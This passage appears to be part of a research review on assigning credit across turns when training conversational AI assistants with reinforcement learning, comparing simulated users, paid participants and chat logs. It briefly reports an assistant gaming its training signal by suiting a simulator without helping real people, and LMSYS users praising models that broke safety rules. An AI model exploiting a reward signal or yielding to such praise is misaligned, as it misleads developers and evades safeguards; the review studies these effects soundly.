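Giving every turn the same score can work badly even when there are only two turns. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search Wikipedia in the first turn and answer a trivia question in the second. When they rewarded only the final result, the model stopped searching and got no answers right. When they also rewarded successful searches but combined all the rewards into one score for both turns, it got 33% right. Crediting the search rewards to the search turn raised this to 50%. However, it is immediately clear whether a search worked, which is rarely true of a question to a user.

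### Dividing the cost is easier than dividing the success

The user reaches the goal only at the end of the conversation but spends time on every turn. The table counts the time the user spends reading each response and typing a reply, at a cost weight of 0.05 per minute.

| Assistant's response | Minutes | Reward for this turn | Reward from this turn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first wrong draft | 3 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
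| A: second wrong draft | 3 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| A: right letter | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: question | 0.6 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| B: right letter | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If each turn were scored only on its own minutes, the assistant would learn to ask needless questions. A question takes just 0.6 minutes, compared with 2 for the letter, so it would score better even when the request is complete and asking only delays the user. A turn's score must also include the time spent on work it causes later, such as repairing a wrong draft.

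The last column does this by adding up the rewards from each turn to the end. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, use the general form, called reward-to-go:

reward-to-go of turn t = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

When the discount factor γ is 1, later rewards count in full. Lowering γ to 0.8 reduces the credit for B's opening question from 0.87 to 0.69 and for A's first draft from 0.60 to 0.31. Discounting therefore penalises long conversations even before the developer chooses a cost weight.

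Reward-to-go can also penalize a turn for mistakes made after it. It counts the whole drop from 0.87 to 0.60 against A's first draft, although the second draft caused more than half of it.

Dividing credit among turns more carefully doesn't always help much. Qian and colleagues trained models with simulated users on tasks such as booking travel and guessing what the user had in mind. They varied how they divided rewards among turns and how they scored the whole conversation, and the scoring method mattered more consistently. A developer should probably decide how to score the whole conversation first.

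### Replaying a conversation from the same point

The most direct way to measure a turn's contribution is to return to the moment before it and try a different response. The assistant finishes both versions of the conversation, and the researcher compares the final rewards. Zhang proves that the average difference over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the turn's effect, provided the starting point is restored exactly and both versions continue under the same conditions. The estimate depends on the alternative, so a question gets more credit when compared with a wrong draft than with a right one.

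CollabLLM's simulated futures use this idea. A developer can restart a conversation with a simulated user from an earlier point by feeding the transcript back in and restoring any hidden information the simulator was keeping. This doesn't work with a real person, who would remember the first response.

Ordinary logs are a poor substitute, and Zhang shows that they may not be enough to tell even whether a turn helped or hurt. Suppose the assistant asked a question in half of the logged conversations and drafted immediately in the other half, and all of them succeeded. The first half might have failed without the question, while the second half would have succeeded either way. Or the first half might not have needed the question, while users in the second half would have left if asked. The logs would be the same in both scenarios, even though questions help in the first and hurt in the second.

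Replaying also takes a lot of computation. Wei and colleagues' method tries G responses at every turn but the last, which takes G^(K−1) conversations for K turns. With eight responses per turn, a five-turn conversation requires 4,096 versions and a ten-turn conversation more than 134 million. Branching separately from each turn of one finished conversation takes far less. For a five-turn conversation, three continuations from each turn add at most 45 simulated turns.

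### Unpredictable users

Replaying the same response can give a different result each time, because the user's reply is partly random. One user answers B's question in 20 words, another ignores it and a third decides to phone instead of sending a letter. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, point out that even users with the same goal differ in how they phrase their requests and interact. Estimating the expected result from a given point therefore takes many conversations.

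Credit estimates are noisiest for early turns because every later reply adds randomness to the outcome. Early turns are also where a good question can save the most work.

Using the same simulated user in both versions of a conversation removes some of the noise in the difference between their results, since the user's habits and preferences affect both. If this halves the noise, detecting the effect of the font question takes about 200 pairs of conversations instead of 800. Researchers can't do this with a real person, so they need more conversations or a larger effect.

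### Predicting the rest of the conversation

Instead of playing out many futures, a developer can train a second model, called a critic or value model, to predict the reward still to come. A turn's credit is then:

credit = reward for this turn + predicted future reward after it − predicted future reward before it

If the predictions are right, G's conversation works out as follows:

| G's response | Predicted before | Reward for this turn | Predicted after | Credit |
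|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful question | 0.70 | −0.03 | 0.90 | +0.17 |
| Font question | 0.90 | −0.03 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| Right letter | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The font question now gets negative credit even though the conversation went well. But the critic learns its predictions from the same noisy conversations, and if it is wrong about the value of questions, it will give them the wrong credit.

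Some methods make prediction easier by using information the assistant doesn't have. *SWEET-RL* (2025) gives such information to the critic during training and reports gains of 6 percentage points on collaborative programming and design tasks. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents without a critic. After each step, it measures the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the known correct answer. A search that raises this probability earns credit even if the agent later fails, while a repeated search that adds nothing earns none. This works for training tasks with known answers, but most people who ask for a letter have no correct version to compare it with.

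Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, developed a method called REFUEL, which uses the assistant itself to learn the value of each response. The assistant talks to a simulated user, returns to a randomly chosen turn, writes another response and finishes the conversation again. Training then adjusts the assistant so that:

(1/η) × (change in log-probability of response 1 − change in log-probability of response 2) ≈ reward of conversation 1 − reward of conversation 2

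Here η controls the size of the change. If the responses are B's question and A's first draft, the rewards differ by 0.27. With η at 1, training multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.27, or 1.31, so an even choice becomes 57% to 43%. The difference from one pair is noisy, but fitting many pairs averages out the noise. Because the assistant trains on conversations it has just produced, it also learns to continue after its own mistakes rather than after another model's mistakes in older training data.

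Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter model simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with those of the original model in 500 conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of all five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
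| Best method that trained only the last turn | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL did better than the much larger model in the fourth and fifth turns, though not on average. Its lead over the best last-turn method is less certain, since each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points. The reward was a general quality score for the conversation, with no separate term for the user's effort.

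### Comparing two finished conversations

Lang and colleagues use preferences instead of scores. In their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization, a judge sees two finished conversations that began the same way and picks the better one. The value of a response is the probability that the judge will prefer the conversation it leads to over another by the current assistant, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Training aims for an assistant that no other assistant would beat in more than half of such comparisons.

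This removes the need to assume that every conversation has a fixed underlying score. A judge might prefer conversation 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, which no set of scores can reproduce. But the comparison doesn't show which turn made the difference, so Lang and colleagues also train a critic to assign each turn a share of the result.

The method was tested on a model that played a teacher. A second model played a student, and the teacher had to find out how the student preferred to learn, for instance through discussions rather than lectures. In tests with 3-billion-parameter models, Gemini Ultra judged the new method's lessons better than those of a teacher trained on single responses in 95% of comparisons, and better than those of a teacher trained on a score for the whole conversation in 86%.

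One of Lang and colleagues' comparisons is awkward for methods that judge a response by the conversation it leads to. They trained one teacher with a judge that had to guess each response's effect on the lesson, and another with a judge that saw how the lesson continued. The second teacher's lessons won only 48.5% of comparisons with the first teacher's. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of a response's value become outdated as the teacher changes during training. If so, it would be better to generate new conversations throughout training, as the best version of CollabLLM did.

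In another experiment, a car dealer had to sell at the highest price. An assistant trained only on which of two conversations ended better earned 58.6 on average, about as much as one trained directly on the price (58.4). So comparisons can replace a numerical score. But they reflect the user's effort only if the judge considers it, and the judge of the lessons was told to look for clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation, not speed.

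### Splitting the final reward among turns

Wang and colleagues' method, Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization, learns how to divide the final reward without asking anyone to rate individual turns. It starts with two copies of a language model. One stays fixed and the other becomes a reward model. Each token the assistant writes earns:

token reward = β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under the fixed model)

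A token's reward is 0.69 × β if the reward model assigns it twice the probability that the fixed model does, and −0.69 × β if it assigns half the probability. Wang and colleagues add up these token rewards over the conversation and train the reward model until the total predicts how well the conversation ended. Text that tends to appear in successful conversations then gets a higher total.

The next step is to add up the token rewards within each turn. Rewards for single tokens are erratic. During training, words such as "with" and "please" gained and lost large rewards, while the totals for turns settled quickly. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) also adds up differences in log-probability within each turn, for an agent in a simulated household, and attributes part of its method's gain to this step.

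In the last step, a softmax turns the totals into shares of the final reward:

share of turn k = exp(total of turn k / η) / sum of exp(total / η) over all turns

Suppose B's question totals 1.2, the letter totals 0.2, and η is 1. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.2) is 1.22, so the question gets 3.32 / 4.54 = 73% of the reward and the letter gets 27%. If the task score is 1, the turns earn 0.73 and 0.27. Lowering η to 0.5 raises the question's share to 88%, and a very high η splits the reward almost equally.

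No turn's share of the reward is negative, so a wasted question in a successful conversation still receives some reward. Training discourages the question only if the same turn received more in the other conversations in the group. A failed conversation has no reward to divide, so a good question in it receives none.

Wang and colleagues calculate the length penalty directly from the number of tokens in each turn and apply it to that turn, so they don't need to work out which turn is responsible for it.

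A model with 3 billion parameters was trained to tutor in maths, write documents and give medical recommendations to simulated users. The five alternatives in the table differ in how they assign credit. All the trained versions use GRPO except the one with a critic. The maths column gives the percentage of correct answers, the writing column measures overlap with a target document, and the medical column gives a language model's score for the diagnosis and advice.

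| How the turns get credit | Maths | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Same reward for every turn | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random split | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| A language model judges each turn | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Critic | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Separate reward for each token | 30.2 | 39.5 | 56.4 |
| Turn totals | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| Turn totals turned into shares | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

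Shares gave the best results in maths and medicine, though they beat the language-model judge by only half a point in maths. In writing, they beat the shared reward by 3.5 points, but the assistant wrote 980 tokens per conversation instead of 360. If each token is a word, reading the extra text takes 2.6 minutes. At the letter's cost weight of 0.05 per minute, the penalty for that time would be more than three times the gain. Wang and colleagues' penalty is much smaller. They give it as 0.000005 per token, although their reported combined scores fit a penalty ten times as large.

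To check whether the credit went to sensible turns, three experts picked the best and worst turn in 32 conversations. The method's picks matched theirs on 48 of the 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro's picks matched on 58, so a strong language model can judge turns better than this method, but using one throughout training would be slow and expensive. But the experts judged the quality of the responses, and a well-written response isn't always the one that changed the outcome.

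### What the user's next message reveals

All these methods work backwards from the end of the conversation, but users often reveal much earlier whether something went wrong. In emotional support conversations, *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate a simulated user's unmet emotional needs after each response. A response earns credit for reducing those needs immediately and for reductions later in the conversation. After this training, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.2 on a test of emotional support, compared with 73.6 after GRPO. *EIBench* (2026) also rewards changes in the user's emotions, but takes them from the user simulator, which already tracks them. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns a simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual responses.

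Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use a simpler signal for customer service agents. They classify the user's next message and give the previous turn a score:

| What the user does next | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms, ends the conversation or supplies information the agent asked for | +1 |
| Replies vaguely | 0 |
| Asks what the agent meant, challenges a solution or changes their mind | −1 |

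In the letter example, B's question earns +1 when the user supplies the missing facts, and each of A's wrong drafts earns −1. The method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, compares each score with those at the same point in other attempts at the task:

advantage of a turn = advantage from the final result + 0.5 × advantage from the user's reaction

The second term is especially useful when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, because the final result then doesn't distinguish one attempt from another. This happened in 39% of groups with the smaller of two models and 31% with the larger.

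Zhao and colleagues trained both models on airline and retail tasks and tested them on nine sets of tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Tasks | 8B, final result only | 8B, with reactions | 14B, final result only | 14B, with reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine sets | 34.7 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 |
| Two telecom sets | 30.3 | 47.4 | 38.5 | 83.2 |
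| Other seven sets | 35.9 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 44.0 |

Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from telecom tasks, where users change settings on their own phones and report what happened. Their next message often shows whether the agent's last instruction worked. An airline customer usually can't see whether the agent entered the right booking.

The content and timing of the reactions both mattered. In a single run with the smaller model, matching each reaction to the correct turn raised the average from 34.7% to 39.4%. Moving each reaction to a neighbouring turn lowered it to 33.9%, and assigning scores at random lowered it to 32.7%.

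A user's reaction can still be about something other than the previous turn. People change their minds for reasons unrelated to the assistant, yet the method penalises that turn anyway. If the user notices in turn 5 that a date from turn 2 is wrong, the method penalises turn 4. Users can also approve of mistakes. In the Copilot study, programmers agreed with most of the assistant's wrong verdicts. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by giving reactions less weight than the final result, but that helps only if the final result is correct.

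The reactions in the experiment were also unusually easy to classify, because the simulator privately recorded the purpose of each message it wrote, such as challenging a solution. With real users, a program would have to infer the purpose from the message alone, and "fine, whatever" could mean that the user is satisfied or has given up.

### Better recovery, not better single steps

Training on complete conversations may improve the final result without teaching the assistant to make fewer mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined this in agents working on tasks that didn't involve people. The agents wrote code, queried databases, used software tools and crossed a grid in a game.

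Researchers put agents in the same situation before and after training and compared their next actions. The trained agent did better in only 47% of coding situations and 43% of game situations. When they inserted a mistake just beforehand, the figures rose to 67% and 66%. After such a mistake, the trained agent went on to succeed in 39% of coding tasks, compared with 23% for the untrained one. Multi-turn training had mainly improved the agent's ability to recover from errors and keep going.

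Recovery takes extra turns, so the advantage shrinks when turns are scarce. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts. "Varied limits" refers to BudgetMix, in which Zhu and colleagues vary the turn limit from task to task during training and tell the agent how many turns remain.

| Task and turns allowed | Untrained | Standard training | Varied limits |
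|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, a quarter of the turns | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Coding, all turns | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Databases, a quarter of the turns | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Databases, all turns | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Game, a quarter of the turns | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| Game, all turns | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |

Dividing credit among turns solved only part of the problem. In the game, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move, rewarding good moves helped when turns were limited. On the software tools, where no such calculation exists, two methods that credit steps separately solved 3.4% and 4.2% of tasks with a quarter of the turns, compared with 2.5% for ordinary GRPO.

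Standard training gives an agent little reason to avoid a mistake it can fix before the limit. Such mistakes are why the user goes through three drafts with A but only one with B. A cost weight might have the same effect as varied limits, since each repair lowers the reward even if the conversation eventually succeeds. It would also apply to conversations that never come near a limit, where most users are likely to lose patience first.

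## Where can data on whole conversations come from?

To train an assistant on whole conversations, developers need thousands of them, each with a goal, a result and a record of the user's effort. They can pay people to talk to the assistant, have another language model play the user, or use logs of real users' conversations.

| | Paid participants | Simulated users | Logs of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
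| User's goal | Assigned or chosen from a list | Written into the simulator's instructions | Rarely recorded |
| Success | A program or the participant can judge it | A program or a language model can judge it | Someone has to infer it |
| Trying two responses at the same point | Not with the same person | Yes | No |
| User's time | Measurable | Estimated from word counts | Only the gaps between messages |
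| Price per conversation | About $4 to $10 | Computation only | Almost nothing extra |

### Paying people to talk to an assistant

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) paid participants $10 each for a session with an expected length of 40 minutes. Each participant wrote a text with an AI assistant over at least five turns. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would cost $100,000 before fees and take about 6,700 hours, or about 4,700 hours if sessions averaged 28 minutes, as they did in the CollabLLM study.

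Other researchers have paid less. *SimulatorArena* (2025) paid annotators $6.50 for writing a document with an assistant and $7.50 for a maths tutoring session, or about $20 an hour. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) paid people $4 to $6 for a chat and an interview that together took 25 minutes on average.

Ratings are far cheaper to collect than whole conversations. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took about 56 seconds per judgement. Ten thousand judgements would take about 160 hours and cost $2,400 at the $15 an hour that Suh and colleagues paid.

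Training also uses up conversations quickly. GRPO compares several attempts at the same request, so with groups of four, 10,000 conversations cover only 2,500 requests. Each attempt needs a different person, so that nobody remembers an earlier one. The assistant also changes during training, so conversations from the first week may be a poor guide to how it behaves in the third. Small effects are especially expensive to detect. It took about 1,600 conversations to show that assistant G's question about fonts wasn't worth asking, which would cost $16,000 at $10 each.

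Having people label individual turns afterwards adds to the cost. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a study of chatbot evaluation, labelling every turn cost about ten times as much as labelling whole dialogues.

A real conversation also shows only one continuation. If the user answers B's question, nobody finds out what the same user would have done with A's draft. Suh and colleagues partly addressed this by showing participants two assistants' responses side by side in every turn and continuing from the one they preferred. This compares responses directly, but it can't show how much effort either assistant alone would require, because participants read two responses instead of one and the finished conversation may contain turns from both assistants. Participants spent a median of 78 seconds writing a message and 128 seconds choosing between the responses, so most of the recorded time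 went into a task that ordinary users don't have.

### When the goal isn't the user's own

When researchers assign a goal, such as writing a letter, they know what would count as success. But participants get the same payment whether the letter is good or bad and won't have to send it, so they have less reason to check the facts or object to a tedious question from the assistant.

Study rules can change behaviour further. Suh and colleagues didn't let participants stop before five turns. Wu and colleagues told the CollabLLM participants to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. People who follow these instructions hold back information until asked, which makes clarifying questions look more useful than they would be with someone who pastes in everything at the start.

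Some participants also play their part badly. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited people to play customers with a problem described on the screen. One of the researchers checked 51 of the conversations by hand and failed 11, for reasons such as participants ignoring the instructions or answering the survey carelessly. The team used a language model to filter out such cases. They also acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a real need.

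Letting people choose their own topic helps a little. Suh and colleagues offered a list of writing goals and asked participants preparatory questions, such as who would read the text. A participant who picks "learning a language as an adult" may know the subject well but still doesn't need a blog post about it.

### Does practice with simulated users help real ones?

A simulated user is available at any hour and can return to any point in a conversation. But an assistant may learn to do well with the simulator without getting better at helping people. To measure this, Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in the same way but with different simulators.

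All the simulators in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest, a role-playing simulator, received a goal and instructions to act like a human user. Another began with a real user's first message, and a third had a personality trait, such as impatience. For the fourth, the researchers trained the model further on users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, so that it learned to write what real users write.

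The goals also came from WildChat. A language model read each conversation and summarised what the user seemed to want. Simulated conversations lasted up to five turns. Two other language models then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for the quality of the responses. These judges were given the user's goal, but the assistant wasn't. The reward had no term for the user's effort.

The researchers then had 283 people compare the untrained assistant with two of the trained ones on writing tasks:

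| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the simulator fitted to real messages, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the role-playing one | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training the assistant with the role-playing simulator raised its score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but made no detectable difference to people. A developer who tested the assistant only on the simulator would have reported a large improvement.

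Testing on a different simulator would have revealed part of the problem. The two assistants scored almost the same when the role-playing simulator acted as the user. When the fitted simulator did, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 72.9 and the one trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5.

Making the role-playing simulators more realistic improved the assistant's results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which a model writes the next response and judges check it against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training raised this to 53.6% with the simplest simulator, 57.7% with the one that had a personality, and 61.5% with the fitted one. Using a larger, more capable model for role-play did not significantly improve the result, but using a larger fitted simulator did, raising it to 64.8%, perhaps because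 it imitated real messages more accurately.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single responses, using the opening parts of real conversations and no simulator. This assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, more than any assistant trained on role-play and about as many as the one trained with the fitted simulator of standard size. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single responses to a fixed history, and the researchers didn't test this assistant with people. Still, training on whole conversations with an unrealistic user may be less effective than training on single responses to real users.

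Role-playing simulators can be useful, since Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM with one and it still helped real writers. Their assistant was larger and their reward included length and interactivity, so it's unclear which difference mattered. The gains in Suh and colleagues' study may not extend to effort, because some participants found the best assistant's responses too long and its reward didn't discourage length.

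### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with people directly. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps airline and retail customers by looking up and changing records in a database. A language model normally plays the customer. They gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people, collecting three conversations per task, and to 31 language models. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

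They summarise the likeness between a simulator and people in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how the user deals with uncertainty, and signs of frustration or a change of plan. Each combines several counts, and a count is scored as follows:

likeness = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (simulator's value + people's value)

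For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48. A second score measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people, on both easy and hard tasks, and a third measures whether the simulator rates the conversation as people do.

| Score | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
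|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Dealing with uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Frustration and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31. The index depends on which behaviours the researchers chose to count and on weighting all six scores equally, so the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 is hard to interpret. The individual differences are clearer. About 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to volunteer names and order numbers that people gave only when asked. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators politely suggested something else.

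These cooperative customers made the agent look better. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. In one task, returning an air purifier, the simulated customer answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. The person typed little more than a name and a postcode, ran into a login error, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns.

Simulated users also gave the agent higher overall ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, and it rated the agent as much more human-like. But its judgments of whether the task had succeeded were slightly stricter than people's.

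People also disagreed with the benchmark's own measure of success, a program that checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. It isn't clear which judgment is right, because customers can't see the database, but some tasks have more than one acceptable solution and earlier audits had found errors in the benchmark. The program also gives a correct refusal the same mark as a completed request.

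Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back. It became less polite, which made it more like people, but it now expressed doubt about twice as often as they did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

UserLM-8B's low score seems to count against Suh and colleagues' work, since its developers also trained it on users' messages from WildChat. Zhou and colleagues think the small specialised models had trouble following the detailed customer instructions. WildChat users also ask for stories and code more often than they make customer-service requests, so a simulator trained on their messages may work for a writing assistant but fail to imitate an airline customer. Nor is a more lifelike simulator always more useful for training. Suh and colleagues found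 that some measures of likeness, such as message length, correlated with better-trained assistants, while others, such as capitalisation, did not.

### What a patient user does to the measured cost

None of these simulators gets tired, and most rarely end a conversation. Suh and colleagues found that role-playing simulators almost never did, whereas the fitted one usually stopped when the real user had. If the simulator never ends the conversation and the assistant can't, every conversation runs to the turn limit. A penalty per turn then lowers all rewards by the same amount, so the assistant learns nothing from it.

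Leaving out users who quit also changes which behaviour looks best. If the assistant's first guess at the 480-word letter is right 80% of the time, drafting immediately scores 0.84 on average and asking first scores 0.87. Training with simulated users who answer every question will therefore teach the assistant to ask. But if more than about 3% of real users close the chat when they see a question, drafting scores higher. Real users also give up after a wrong draft, so the better choice depends on how often they leave in each case, which the simulator doesn't show.

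Other habits make questions look less useful than they are. For example, if a simulator gives all the facts in its first message, questions look pointless. Nobody can tell in advance whether a given simulator will overstate or understate the value of questions.

Inflated success rates alone do less damage, because a simulator that raised every assistant's rate by 14 points would leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking can become wrong when an assistant gains extra points by suiting the simulator, for instance by asking questions that are easy for a simulated user but hard for a person. Sun and colleagues' agent asked real programmers questions of this kind.

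### Conversations people were having anyway

Logs of ordinary use record people who have real needs and can leave whenever they like. WildChat offered users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the logs. Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a website where people compare models, so many of its requests are meant to test the models rather than to get something done.

Logs usually don't record what the user wanted. A language model can guess the goal from the messages, but the guess depends on how far the conversation got. If someone needs a letter to a landlord, gets a useless first draft and leaves, the log looks like a short, successful request for a letter.

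A user who stops replying may therefore be satisfied or have given up. In a pilot for *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project in which people report on their own use of language models, 61.5% of conversations included a follow-up message. Participants said that 30% of these had failed, compared with 12% of the conversations that ended after one exchange. In 100 conversations, that makes about 23 failures, nearly 5 of them without a follow-up. A program that counted conversations with a follow-up as failures and the rest as successes would miss a fifth of the failures, and 70% of the conversations it marked as failures would not have failed.

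Satisfied users seldom announce it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback or added detail | 26.5% |
| The same request again, with nothing new | 4.8% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.3% |

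Nearly a third of the messages were further attempts at something the user had already asked for. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were attempts with feedback. Logs are therefore a good source of examples of repair, even when they don't show whether the repair worked.

### Learning from what users write next

Jin and colleagues at Meta turned these messages into training data with a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. When a user's message shows that a response fell short, a language model rewrites the response to take the message into account. DPO then trains the assistant to prefer the rewrite to the original. The assistant also receives a short description of the user's preferences, drawn from that user's earlier conversations.

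Many requests get no follow-up. For those, the assistant writes 64 responses, and a reward model given the description of the user picks the best and the worst.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B. A language model compared the assistant's responses with ChatGPT's original ones on quality and fit with the user. The untrained assistant won 32.5% of comparisons. Training on responses rewritten without the user's feedback raised this to 46.3%, and training on responses rewritten with the feedback raised it to 52.0%. Ten people who each judged 50 responses preferred the assistant trained with feedback to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

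The researchers used reward models to remove low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original. Without this step, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. So judgements of single responses still determined which users' reactions the assistant learned from.

These conversations also record only one continuation each. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama write new responses to fit around them. Each complaint was therefore a reaction to ChatGPT's original response, not to the one Llama wrote.

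Rewriting also trains the wrong behavior when the user's message contains new facts. Suppose assistant A drafts the letter with the wrong date and the user corrects it. The rewrite has the right date, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce that letter from the original request, which didn't mention the date. It would have been better to ask for the date, but the method creates only improved answers. A description of the user may supply lasting preferences, such as a formal tone, but not the date of next week's meeting.

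Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, suspect a similar problem in their own results. They had GPT-4o-mini replace responses that users had been unhappy with, either from scratch or using the user's feedback, and trained two small models on each set. Training on the responses written with feedback gave better scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worse scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. One explanation they offer is that the models learned to guess at unstated wishes, which makes responses worse when the request already says exactly what the user wants.

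They also tried a simpler method that encourages responses users praised and discourages those they criticised. It improved some scores and lowered others. Praise was a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, many users who praised a response were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and praised it when it did.

### How much does the next message reveal?

Before an assistant can learn from feedback, a program has to find it. When Liu and colleagues labelled messages by hand, two annotators agreed reasonably well. GPT-4o-mini did much worse on complete conversations. It found 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback actually were.

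The annotators had only the text to go by, so they may have been wrong too. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. It tested whether a program could detect these responses from the user's next message. Of the messages tested, 17.8% followed a response the user had marked. On the paper's scale, random guessing scores 17.8 and perfect detection scores 100. The best detector scored 33.2, and GPT-5.1, reading only the user's message, scored about 26.

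One of the small models scored 32.0 from the assistant's response alone, almost as high as with the user's message, so the message added little that this model could use in such a small data set. The test also leaves out users who were so dissatisfied that they never wrote again.

The errors show why detecting dissatisfaction is hard. One user responded to a long Instagram biography with "SHORTER", which is easier to recognise as a complaint when read with the user's earlier message. Another pasted in a line of code that had little to do with the previous response, and detectors mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' messages to a coding assistant, needed a "Cannot Judge" label for cases like a new error message pasted in without comment.

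Logs are still useful despite this kind of noise. Averaging over millions of messages would remove most random mistakes, but not the bias caused by differences between users. Polite users, expert users and users who give up silently differ in what they write, so an assistant trained on complaints will learn mostly from people who complain.

### Seeing the same person again

A reaction that is hard to interpret the first time may become clear when it recurs. If someone asks for shorter answers in five separate sessions, this is probably a lasting preference, and an assistant that remembered the first request could have saved the user the other four.

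Hao and colleagues use repeated sessions in this way. Their assistant stores preferences that users express, such as "show each step when solving algebra", and selects some to apply to each new request. A simple program scores the selection based on the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" score −1, words such as "thanks" or "continue" score up to +1, and a change of subject weakens the score. The scores adjust a list of numbers for each user, which affects the preferences the assistant selects next time, but they don't change the language model.

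A bad reaction may have nothing to do with the chosen preferences, so the program also estimates how much they contributed to it. The score has a large effect if the assistant had found no relevant preference, but only a small one if it had found one and the user was still unhappy, because the answer itself was then probably at fault. When the researchers removed this step, the numbers drifted badly.

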